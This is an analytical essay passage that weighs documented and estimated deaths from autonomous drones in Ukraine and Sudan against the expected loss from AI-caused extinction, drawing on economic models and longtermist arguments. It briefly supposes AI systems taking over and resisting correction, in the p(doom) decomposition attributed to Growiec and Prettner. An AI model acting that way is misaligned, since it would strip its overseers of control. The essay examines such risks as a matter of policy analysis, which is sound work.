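Official rules do not draw a sharp line either. A Pentagon directive, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, notes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the directive leaves some doubt about what is appropriate, especially where jamming is heavy. He also points out that a software update can change what a weapon does within a week. Autonomous weapons are therefore much harder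 to count than tanks.

### The 2024 test near Bakhmut

The earlier of the two lethal cases became public in June 2026, about two years after it happened. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a battlefield test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front and switched to a "Terminator mode", cutting their communications link, searching a defined area and attacking what they found.

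The AI-controlled drones sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that human operators later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

This evidence is thin. It comes from one man, a drone maker speaking at a press event in the Ukrainian embassy in London. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it is unlikely to, since Ukraine officially prohibits AI from choosing human targets in the final stage of an attack. Nobody watched the strike as it happened. The later flights could show that soldiers were dead, but not easily what had killed them, because the area was heavily contested.

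Some writers have nevertheless dropped the caveats. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) states as fact that the drones killed at least two combatants. That may well be true, because the technology was feasible in 2024 and Kokhanovskyy was admitting to something his government forbids. But Kokhanovskyy was also advertising what his industry can do, at an event where officials said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

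The comments under the Tom's Hardware article mention an older possible case, in which a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone reportedly attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020. Nobody who launched drones there has admitted to using them autonomously.

### The July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the second case is better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

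Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this drone and from others that had struck the city. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. The computer from the fatal strike was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and the code listing the types of object it should attack, such as propane tanks. They concluded that a person had chosen the petrol station and that the software chose what to hit there.

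The missing antennas and the radio silence show that nobody was steering the drone. They don't show that it selected its own target, because a drone with fixed coordinates would be just as silent. The evidence for that is the code, which only Ukrainian officials have described. Kramer's colleagues photographed the minicomputers in two other Molniya drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the published report.

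Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but reports of autonomous drones came before the deaths. Three days before the strike, 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026) reported that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia on a mass scale, and that drone detectors did not pick them up. Ukrainian officials date the first Russian tests there to May.

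Even if the investigators are right on every point, it is unclear how far autonomy caused these deaths. The drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station and exploded near people sheltering there. It did not misidentify them as a target. A human pilot might have cleared the building, or seen the people and turned away, but might also have crashed in the same place. Russia could also have attacked the petrol station with an ordinary drone.

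Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing on 13 November 2026, still named only these two lethal cases. Ukraine has been testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, but there are no reports of deaths from those attacks. The true number could be higher than five, because an autonomous drone leaves no operator's log and often no video, so an army could easily hide its use.

### Deaths from drones of all kinds

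UN monitors verified that the war in Ukraine killed 2,957 civilians between January and October 2026, compared with 2,127 in the same months of 2025. The three people killed at the petrol station account for about one in a thousand of the 2026 deaths.

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) also breaks down the 372 deaths in October. Long-range missiles and drones killed 177 people, glide bombs 92 and short-range drones 68. The summary does not separate long-range drones from missiles, so drones of all kinds killed between 68 and 245 civilians that month. Short-range drones alone killed 226 in 2024 and 577 in 2025, according to the mission's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026).

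These are minimum figures, because the monitors count only deaths they can verify and have little access to occupied territory or Russia. Russian authorities reported at least 149 deaths in those places in October, and the monitors could not check most of them. CIT (2026), a group that logs strikes on both sides of the front line, counted at least 2,919 civilian deaths in 2025, about 400 more than the UN total.

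Drones kill far more soldiers than civilians, though the numbers for soldiers are much less certain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that 325,000 Russian and up to 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers have died since 2022, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put Russian deaths in 2025 at about 110,000. The Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press (2026), which cites that figure, projects 260,000 for 2026. NATO estimates up to 25,000 a month, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine*. All these estimates come from Ukraine or countries that support it.

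AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports that Latvian intelligence attributes 70% to 80% of the killed and injured on both sides to drones. If 70% also holds for deaths alone, drones killed roughly 100,000 soldiers in a year, based on Syrskyi's figure of 110,000 Russian deaths and about 35,000 Ukrainian deaths (a quarter of the four-year total). Using the projection for 2026 and a share of 80% gives a figure closer to 240,000. The rest of the calculation uses 100,000, which is probably low.

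Drones also kill on this scale outside Ukraine. In Sudan, drone strikes killed more than 1,000 civilians in roughly the first half of 2026, the UN human rights chief Volker Türk told the Human Rights Council. He also named DR Congo, Myanmar and the Middle East. DW reports his figures together with his call to regulate autonomous weapons, but the Sudanese total covers all drones, not only autonomous ones.

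Most of these deaths involved human operators, so citing the total for all drones would greatly overstate the harm from autonomous weapons. Some of the operators meant to kill civilians. A UN commission found that Russian forces had targeted civilians with short-range drones along more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro River. It concluded that the attacks in the Kherson region amounted to the crime against humanity of murder, as ZMINA's *Russian drone attacks on civilians amount to crimes against humanity* (2025) reports. These findings make it hard to argue that having a human at the controls is enough to protect civilians.

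### What autonomy could add

The most immediate military reason to make drones autonomous is jamming, which drowns out the radio signal between pilot and drone. Jamming doesn't affect a drone that needs no signal, and radio detectors can't pick it up. Piloted drones can already avoid jamming by using fibre-optic cables, although the cable limits how far they can fly. Some of the attacks that autonomous drones carry out despite jamming would therefore have happened without autonomy.

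The supply of pilots also limits the number of drone attacks. Pilots need training, they generally fly one drone at a time, and the enemy hunts them. If drones need no pilots, the number of attacks depends mainly on how many drones an army can build or buy. Russia already carries out mass attacks without pilots, and launched about 5,100 long-range attack drones in December 2025. But drones of that type generally fly to fixed coordinates, so they are suited to hitting stationary targets such as power stations and buildings. Software that recognises targets would allow attacks on the same scale against moving targets, including vehicles and people.

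The extra cost is small. Nvidia describes the minicomputer as a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups. The company does not sell it in Russia, but resellers trade it widely. If export restrictions cannot keep the part from Russia, they are unlikely to keep it from a determined armed group. Such a group would still need software that recognises its targets, which is harder to make than the drone but easy to copy once made. Neither of the two known cases involved an armed group.

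Autonomous weapons can also make mistakes. Their recognition software learns patterns from thousands of images, and no one can fully predict how it will respond to a scene unlike those it learned from. It may fail to tell a civilian from a soldier, and no operator is there to call off the attack. Human pilots make different mistakes from one another, whereas a thousand drones with the same software could all make the same one on the same day. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that if the communications link is down, nobody can verify what the drones targeted, even afterwards. That would make such a fault slow to find and fix.

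Mako's larger worry is accidental escalation. If one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, the other will feel pressure to automate its defences, and the two systems could then respond to each other faster than anyone can intervene. He compares this to a "flash crash", when trading programs drive a market down within minutes. The comparison fits in that each program in a flash crash may be working as its designers intended. But exchanges can halt trading and sometimes cancel trades, while nobody can reverse a missile strike. No escalation of this kind between autonomous weapons is known to have happened, so its probability is as much a matter of judgement as that of an AI catastrophe.

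### The case that autonomy saves lives

Some experts think that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons. According to Kramer's summary of the argument, an unguided bomb or artillery shell has no information about what it will hit, whereas a weapon with a camera and recognition software can check before it strikes, though not always perfectly. Such a weapon can also be more accurate than one aimed at fixed coordinates, because the target may have moved or the coordinates may be wrong.

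A fair assessment of autonomous weapons compares them with the weapons that armies use now, which have a poor record. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, even human-controlled GPS-guided missiles and laser-guided bombs have often struck the wrong places. Missiles, long-range drones and glide bombs killed most of the civilians who died in Ukraine in October 2026. If better target recognition prevented even a tenth of the 2,514 civilian deaths that the UN verified for 2025, it would save about 250 lives a year. Autonomy could also save some of the soldiers who now die because they must be near the front to fly drones.

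However, greater precision protects civilians only if the attacker wants to spare them. Short-range drones with human pilots are already among the most precise weapons in the war, and the number of civilians they killed more than doubled in 2025. The Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia targeted petrol stations as well as military recruitment centres. Software that can recognise an ambulance could be set to avoid ambulances or to attack them.

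The argument also assumes that autonomous drones would replace cruder weapons. An army that buys cheap drones and keeps firing as many shells as before will kill more people, however accurate the drones are. So the argument is strong for a military that obeys the law and has limited ammunition, but weak for the war in which the technology is developing.

### Low, middle and high estimates

No one has published a count of the deaths that autonomy adds, but a rough range is possible. Write *D* for the number of people whom drones of all kinds kill in a year, *s* for the share of those deaths that autonomous drones cause, and *x* for the fraction of that share that would not have happened with piloted drones or other weapons. Then:

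extra deaths per year = *D* × *s* × *x*

The last factor is easy to forget. If an autonomous drone kills a soldier whom a piloted drone would have killed an hour later, autonomy has not increased the number of deaths.

The estimates below use *D* = 100,000 and apply to a typical near-future year during a war as large as the one in Ukraine. The values of *s* and *x* are assumptions.

| Estimate | Assumptions | Extra deaths per year |
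|---|---|---|
| Low | Autonomous attacks remain rare tests and cause at most 0.1% of drone deaths, all of them extra | 0 to 100 |
| Middle | Autonomous drones cause 10% to 50% of drone deaths, and 10% to 20% of those are extra | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| High | Autonomy removes the limits set by pilots and jamming, and total drone deaths rise by half or even triple | 50,000 to 200,000 |

The documented record fits the low range for 2026. The middle range seems the best guess for the next few years. Both armies have strong reasons to adopt the technology, and Russia may already have moved beyond occasional tests, but piloted drones are so effective that most of the deaths would probably occur even without it.

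The high range would require a large but conceivable increase in killing. Ukraine says its drones killed or wounded 167,000 Russians between January and late June 2026 (UNITED24 Media, 2026), or about 29,000 a month. Syrskyi wants up to 50,000 a month by the end of the year (Forces News, 2026). That would be a rise of about 70%, but it would not count as a harm of autonomy if it came from piloted drones.

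Peace would change these estimates more than any technical detail would. If the war in Ukraine ended and no other war of its size began, *D* would fall steeply and the extra deaths would fall with it.

The estimate also depends heavily on whether soldiers count. At the October 2026 rate, short-range drones kill about 800 civilians a year in Ukraine, and drones in Sudan kill roughly 2,000 or more. Together, these deaths are about 3% of *D*. If only civilians count, autonomy would add between 30 and 300 deaths a year on the middle assumptions. It might also prevent about 250 a year if better recognition prevented a tenth of the civilian deaths in Ukraine, so it is uncertain whether autonomy would increase or reduce civilian deaths overall.

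None of the three ranges includes accidental escalation into a much larger war. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that autonomous weapons cause a war that kills ten million people. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year, which equals the top of the middle range. Nobody knows whether 1 in 1,000 is even close to right. But if the estimate includes this risk, much of the expected harm from autonomous weapons also comes from an unlikely disaster, so the comparison with AI catastrophe is no longer between a speculative risk and a well-measured one.

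## Which expected loss is larger if only people alive today count?

A 0.001% chance of extinction amounts to about 83,000 expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people now alive. Autonomous weapons will probably add fewer deaths than that in any one year but could well add more over the rest of the century. The ranking therefore depends on whether 0.001% is the risk for the century or for each year. It would also change if the true risk were closer to what most forecasters believe.

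### From a probability to deaths per year

The calculation is 8.3 billion × 0.00001 = 83,000. It gives no weight to people who would otherwise have been born later.

The 83,000 deaths a year are an expected value. No actual year would have that toll, because extinction kills either everyone or no one. Scientists describe asteroid risk the same way. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, puts the expected toll of impacts at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all of it from the largest and rarest ones, although asteroids kill nobody in a normal year.

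The estimates for autonomous weapons are yearly, so the extinction figure must be yearly too. About 74 years remain until the end of 2100.

| If 0.001% is the risk | Expected deaths per year | Compared with the middle estimate for weapons (1,000 to 10,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| in total until 2100 | 1,100 | At the bottom of the range |
| in total over the next ten years | 8,300 | Near the top of the range |
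| in every year | 83,000 | More than eight times the top |

The last row is the closest to the forecasts of informed sceptics, which come to a little over 0.001% a year.

Dividing a risk by the number of years is accurate enough when the risk is tiny, but not when it is large. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, combine published estimates into a 17% chance that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI will kill at least 5 billion people in the next hundred years. Dividing by ten gives a risk of 1.7% per decade, but the correct constant risk is 1.85%, because a 98.15% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe in each decade gives an 83% chance of avoiding one for the whole century.

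The century figure has another weakness if only people alive today count. Most of them will have died of other causes by 2090, so an extinction that year would kill far fewer than 8.3 billion of them. The expected loss from autonomous weapons also falls, because many of the soldiers who might die in 2070 are not yet born. The reduction is larger for the danger that lies further in the future, which is probably AI catastrophe. A horizon of ten or twenty years avoids most of this problem.

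Counting only extinction, however, leaves out disasters that kill many people but not everyone. The superforecasters of 2022 thought AI was 5.6 times as likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 as to cause extinction. If that ratio holds, a 0.001% risk of extinction comes with a 0.0046% risk of a smaller catastrophe that kills at least 830 million people. This adds at least 38,000 expected deaths, for a total of at least 121,000.

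### The break-even probability

Write *N* for the number of people alive, *p* for the probability of extinction and *D* for the expected deaths from the other harm over the same period. The two expected losses are equal when *p* × *N* = *D*, so the break-even probability is:

p* = D / N

Extinction is the larger expected loss whenever its probability is above p*.

| Expected deaths from the other harm | Break-even probability | As a percentage | As odds |
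|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.000012% | 1 in 8.3 million |
| 100,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0012% | 1 in 83,000 |
| 1 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.012% | 1 in 8,300 |

Suppose autonomous weapons have a 50% chance of causing 200,000 extra deaths over some period, and otherwise cause none. The expected loss is 100,000 deaths, about a fifth more than the 83,000 from a 0.001% risk of AI causing extinction over the same period. AI catastrophe would have the larger expected loss if the chance of the 200,000 deaths were 40%, or if the smaller AI catastrophes were included.

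If the risk of extinction is 1%, the expected loss is 83 million deaths, 830 times the expected loss from the weapons. No plausible revision of the weapons estimate could close that gap. Even if 200,000 extra deaths were certain, the expected loss from the weapons would only double.

The middle estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 extra deaths a year adds up to between 74,000 and 740,000 deaths by 2100, if a war as large as the one in Ukraine is always going on somewhere. The break-even probability for the century is then between 0.0009% and 0.009%. At a probability of 0.001%, the two expected losses are almost equal if there are 1,000 extra deaths a year. With the high estimate of 50,000 to 200,000 deaths a year, the break-even probability is between 0.045% and 0.18%.

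Most published forecasts are well above these thresholds. In 2022, the AI experts gave a median risk of extinction from AI of 3% by 2100, which works out to about 3.4 million expected deaths a year. The superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 430,000. Even the 0.088% from the best-scoring superforecasters gives about 100,000. That figure is ten times the top of the middle range for weapons, although the high range for weapons could exceed it.

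The superforecasters of 2022 put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at only 0.0001%, which is 8,300 expected deaths over about eight years, or roughly 1,000 a year. That is the same as the bottom of the middle range for weapons. Someone who trusts the superforecasters can therefore think that autonomous weapons are at least as large a danger as extinction from AI for the rest of this decade, but a much smaller one over the century.

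The weapons estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but informed estimates of extinction risk differ by far more. Better data on drone casualties would therefore settle the comparison only for people who already think the extinction risk is very low.

### The same comparison in money

Governments often do this calculation in money so that they can compare a risk with the cost of reducing it. They usually use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death.

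Shulman and Thornley explain that American agencies estimate the value of a statistical life from what people will pay to lower their risk of dying this year by a small amount, often 1 in 10,000. Researchers can ask people directly, or look at the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs and at what buyers spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms. If the average person would pay $1,000, then 10,000 people would together pay $10 million for a change that should prevent one death among them. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

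At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) risk of extinction is worth $100 to each person. For about 340 million Americans, that is $34 billion, or $10 million for each of the 3,400 American deaths expected from that risk. Applying the American figure to all 8.3 billion people gives $830 billion, although most of the world could not afford to pay that much for safety.

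If every life has the same dollar value, converting deaths to money doesn't change which loss is larger. But American cost-benefit analysis mostly counts benefits to Americans, and autonomous weapons have so far killed people in other countries. A US agency that counted only US citizens would therefore rank even a 0.001% risk of extinction far above autonomous weapons. Ukraine would probably rank autonomous weapons higher. It has perhaps 35 million people, so the same extinction risk means about 350 expected Ukrainian deaths. About a quarter of the soldiers killed by drones in the war are Ukrainian, and applying that share to the middle estimate for autonomous weapons gives 250 to 2,500 Ukrainian deaths *every year*.

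Counting all lives equally, wherever they are, avoids this problem. Measuring the loss in years of life instead of deaths would probably make little difference. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that the average American killed in a catastrophe would lose about 44 years of life, which is similar to what a soldier killed in his early thirties loses.

### Shulman and Thornley: a $400 billion package

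Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

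The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, these are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit could come as late as the end of the decade, and discounting it by 7% a year, the highest rate American regulators use, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to people alive today. The benefits exceed the costs by a good margin.

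These choices are deliberately cautious. If the reduction is 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, and each life is valued at $11.8 million with a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The result depends on the 0.1 points, though, and the argument for that number is short. It is that if we imagine a large set of worlds that all fit the present evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That is plausible if the total risk is almost 2% per decade. But if the risk from AI is 0.001%, the package can't reduce that risk by 0.1 points, because 0.1 points is a hundred times the whole risk.

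With the same cautious assumptions, removing a 0.001% risk of extinction within the decade would be worth about $12 billion to Americans. This is less than the $34 billion above because of the lower value per life and the discounting. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion of their package for AI safety and governance. The benefit would roughly cover that cost only if the spending eliminated the risk entirely. If it removed a tenth of the risk, the benefit would be $1.2 billion.

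### Jones: how much of GDP to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

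His model adds the question of how well the spending works. People divide their income between consumption and safety for about ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Write δ₀ for the risk if nobody spends anything, φ for the share of it that spending could ever remove, and *x* for the amount spent. The remaining risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The number α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values, including initial risks from 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs and was at least 1% in 65% of them. These results give no weight to future generations.

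In a third of the runs, the optimal spending was zero, and these runs are the most relevant to a tiny risk. In Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness multiplied by people's willingness to pay is more than 1. This product is 3 in the baseline but falls to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1%, so the optimal spending is already zero. If the initial risk is 0.001%, the product is 0.003, and any spending would be worthwhile only if it were more than 300 times as effective as Jones assumes.

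The large spending recommendations also look too high on Jones's own numbers. He values an average person's remaining life at about 120 years of consumption by the time the risk arrives. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75% is therefore worth 0.25% × 120 = 0.3 years of GDP, but it costs a full year of GDP. Recommended spending in the baseline is nevertheless almost 1.6 years of GDP over the decade. This seems to be because spending is measured in decades of income, while the value of life is measured in single years. If both used the same unit, recommended spending would be zero even in the baseline.

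This means the case for spending depends on finding measures much cheaper than those in the model, though people should still be willing to pay a lot to remove a 1% risk of death. Shulman and Thornley assume about twenty times as much risk reduction per dollar as the model does, which is the main reason their package passes.

In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending about $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, to reduce extinction risk from AI. This is reasonable if the risk is 1%, because removing one three-hundredth of it would be worth about $113 billion to Americans. If the risk is 0.001%, removing all of it would be worth only $34 billion.

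### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In two other models, how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for the wealth that AI might bring depends heavily on risk aversion, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, but if it is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit no matter how wealthy the person becomes.

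Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. As people get richer, they will give up more consumption for an extra year of life. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth *g*/δ years of consumption, where *g* is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk of extinction. Here *g*/δ is 10, and a year of life in the United States is now worth about 6 years of consumption. With a risk aversion of 1, the value of life rises so slowly that people should continue for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years.

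Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the informal term p(doom) for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They split it into the chances that AI able to do all human work arrives (p₁), takes over (p₂), has goals that conflict with human survival (p₃) or, if its goals are good at first, later goes wrong and resists correction (p₄):

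p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are 50%, the result is about 19%. They then suppose a takeover would raise annual growth from 1.75% to 30%, and ask what risk of immediate extinction would make the gamble no better than going without such AI. The figures below use a 3% discount rate.

| Risk aversion | Extinction risk accepted, Growiec and Prettner | Extinction risk accepted, Jones |
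|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | not given |
| 2 | 0.001% | 4% |
| 3 | not given | 2% |

(One sentence in Growiec and Prettner gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table and later discussion have 0.28%.)

With a risk aversion of 2, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a risk of at most about 0.001% for an enormous increase in wealth, which suggests that a risk of that size is serious even if future generations don't count. In Jones's model, however, the acceptable risk at the same risk aversion is more than 3,000 times as large, even though the growth is slower.

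Growiec and Prettner reach a different result from Jones mainly because they assume a much higher value of life. Their results are consistent with a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. With a risk aversion of 2, this makes one year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones bases his figure of 6 on what people pay for safety. If Growiec and Prettner used that figure, their planner would accept a risk of about 8%. So their 0.001% is weak evidence that people alive today should find such a risk intolerable.

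Growiec and Prettner also estimate what people would pay to make AI safe. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. For a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a 1% risk of a later one, the planner would still give up at least 10%. They associate this second case with Yann LeCun's estimate of under 0.01%, which is misleading because the two 1% risks apply only after an AI takeover, and they illustrate LeCun's view with a takeover chance of just 0.5%. For an overall extinction risk of 0.001%, the same formula gives about 0.02% of consumption a year, or roughly $12 for an American who consumes $56,000.

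Jones's model also implies that if the annual risk were 0.001% instead of 1%, people with a risk aversion of 2 should use AI for about 73 years and accept a total risk of 0.07%.

Medical benefits could justify much larger risks than extra wealth can. In his slides, Jones finds that even people with a risk aversion of 3 should accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI would halve death rates. To someone who counts only present people, a death from cancer is as bad as a death from AI. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so AI that prevented one in 700 of a single year's deaths would offset a 0.001% risk of extinction. Many people would find that conclusion hard to accept, which suggests they care about more than how many present people die.

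### Can a price for small risks apply to everyone at once?

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small, separate risks. Sunstein's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* traces an earlier figure of $6.1 million mostly to studies of workplace and consumer risks. A roofer who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job expects his family and town to survive if the job kills him, so his choice may not reveal anything about how he would value avoiding a risk that would kill them too.

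Part of this objection fails for a risk of 0.001%. The studies typically use changes in risk of about 1 in 10,000, so applying their results to a risk of 1 in 100,000 does not mean extrapolating to a huge danger. A payment of $100 would also barely change the rest of a person's budget. The objection is much stronger for a risk of 1%, where the payment is more than a year's income, and it is decisive for certain extinction. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans would be worth $3,400 trillion, which nobody could pay because it is over a hundred times what the country produces in a year.

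For the same reason, it makes little sense to work backwards from a price for extinction. The judge Richard Posner once estimated that price at $600 trillion, which Mises Daily ridicules, arguing that such things cannot have a dollar value. The $100 figure doesn't depend on such a price, because people trade small risks for money all the time. Posner's estimate also gives a much smaller expected loss, $6 billion (0.001% of $600 trillion) rather than the $830 billion from the value of a statistical life.

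It is harder to account for everyone dying together. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) treats the risk of individual death as something people can partly offset by having children, whereas extinction would kill the children too. A parent who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of only her own death might therefore pay much more to avoid the same risk of extinction. But someone who dies in a war leaves behind people who grieve and may lose income, while extinction leaves no survivors to suffer. Wage studies don't show which effect is larger.

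Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, argues in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that extinction differs in kind from wars and recessions because humanity cannot recover from it. This is true, but most of the benefit of a recovery would go to people not yet born. People alive today would mainly lose the rest of their lives, and the count of 8.3 billion deaths already includes that loss.

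*Averting Catastrophes that Kill* argues that major catastrophes are too big to evaluate separately. If people spent 15% of their income on AI safety, they would have less left for preventing pandemics, and each remaining dollar would matter more to them. Adding up separate estimates of what people would pay could therefore produce a total greater than their income, though this problem hardly arises at $100 a person.

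## How does counting future generations change the comparison?

If future generations also count, the expected loss from a 0.001% risk of extinction can rise from 83,000 lives to 100 billion, far more than any estimate for autonomous weapons. But the larger figure assumes that humanity would survive for an extremely long time after avoiding an AI catastrophe. If other dangers remain high in every later century, the expected loss could be as low as about 500,000 lives, which is within the middle range for autonomous weapons.

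### Parfit's two wars

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with a war that kills everyone. *High risk, low reward*, a 2023 paper by the philosopher David Thorstad on the value of preventing extinction, discusses the example. By number of deaths, the second war is only slightly worse. With 8.3 billion people alive, the first would kill about 8.2 billion and the second 83 million more.

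Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that left some survivors. Survivors could rebuild over several centuries and have descendants, but after extinction nobody would ever be born again. Extinction therefore differs in kind from a large death toll. Autonomous weapons could kill millions of people without much effect on how many are alive in a thousand years, because populations usually recover from wars.

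### How many people could live in the future?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known estimate of the number of future lives in 2013, and Thorstad (2023) examines it in detail in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten thousand trillion. Bostrom called this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and conscious software.

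A 0.001% chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives is an expected loss of 10⁻⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹¹, or 100 billion lives. The high estimate for autonomous weapons, 200,000 extra deaths a year, adds up to about 15 million by 2100. The expected loss from extinction is nearly 7,000 times as large, and the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 680 million.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives a wider range of scenarios. The last column below multiplies its totals by 0.001%.

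| Where people live | Lives per century | Centuries | Future lives | Expected loss at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for about as long as a typical mammal species | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁹ |
| Solar System | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 10²² |
| Milky Way | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ | 10³¹ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10³⁴ | 10¹¹ | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴⁰ |

The second column shows how many people each place could support, not a forecast of how many will live there. The largest scenarios still dominate any average. A 0.01% chance that people fill the Milky Way adds 10³² to the expected number of future lives, so the probabilities of the smaller scenarios hardly matter. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ future lives as their main estimate, but they also run their argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ so that it doesn't depend entirely on speculation about space. With 10¹⁴, a 0.001% risk of extinction still means an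 expected loss of a billion lives, almost 70 times the high estimate for weapons.

### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill use these numbers to defend strong longtermism, the view that our actions matter most for their effects on the far future (roughly everything more than a century away). They argue that in the most important decisions, the best options are all close to the best for the far future and do most of their good there.

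The argument begins with the number of people who could live in the future. It also requires an action whose effects last, since most effects fade within years or decades. Extinction is permanent, because humans are very unlikely to evolve again, and if humanity survives, it tends to keep surviving. An action that makes extinction slightly less likely therefore changes the expected value of the whole future.

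"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares spending to prevent an AI catastrophe with spending on insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The paper assumes at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. At those minimums, the $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. With 10¹⁴ future lives, each $100 saves 100 lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as bednets.

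In that calculation, the money reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If the whole risk were only 0.001%, and $1 billion removed 1% of it, each $100 would save one life in expectation. That is still 40 times as many lives per dollar as bednets save, and $1 billion would need to remove only 1 part in 4,000 of the risk to match them.

Greaves and MacAskill consider a more pessimistic case, in which the risk is 0.001% and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of it. Spending on AI safety then saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets do. They think these assumptions are unreasonable in combination, but admit that this is contentious. They also say there is no hard quantitative evidence on how effective AI safety work is.

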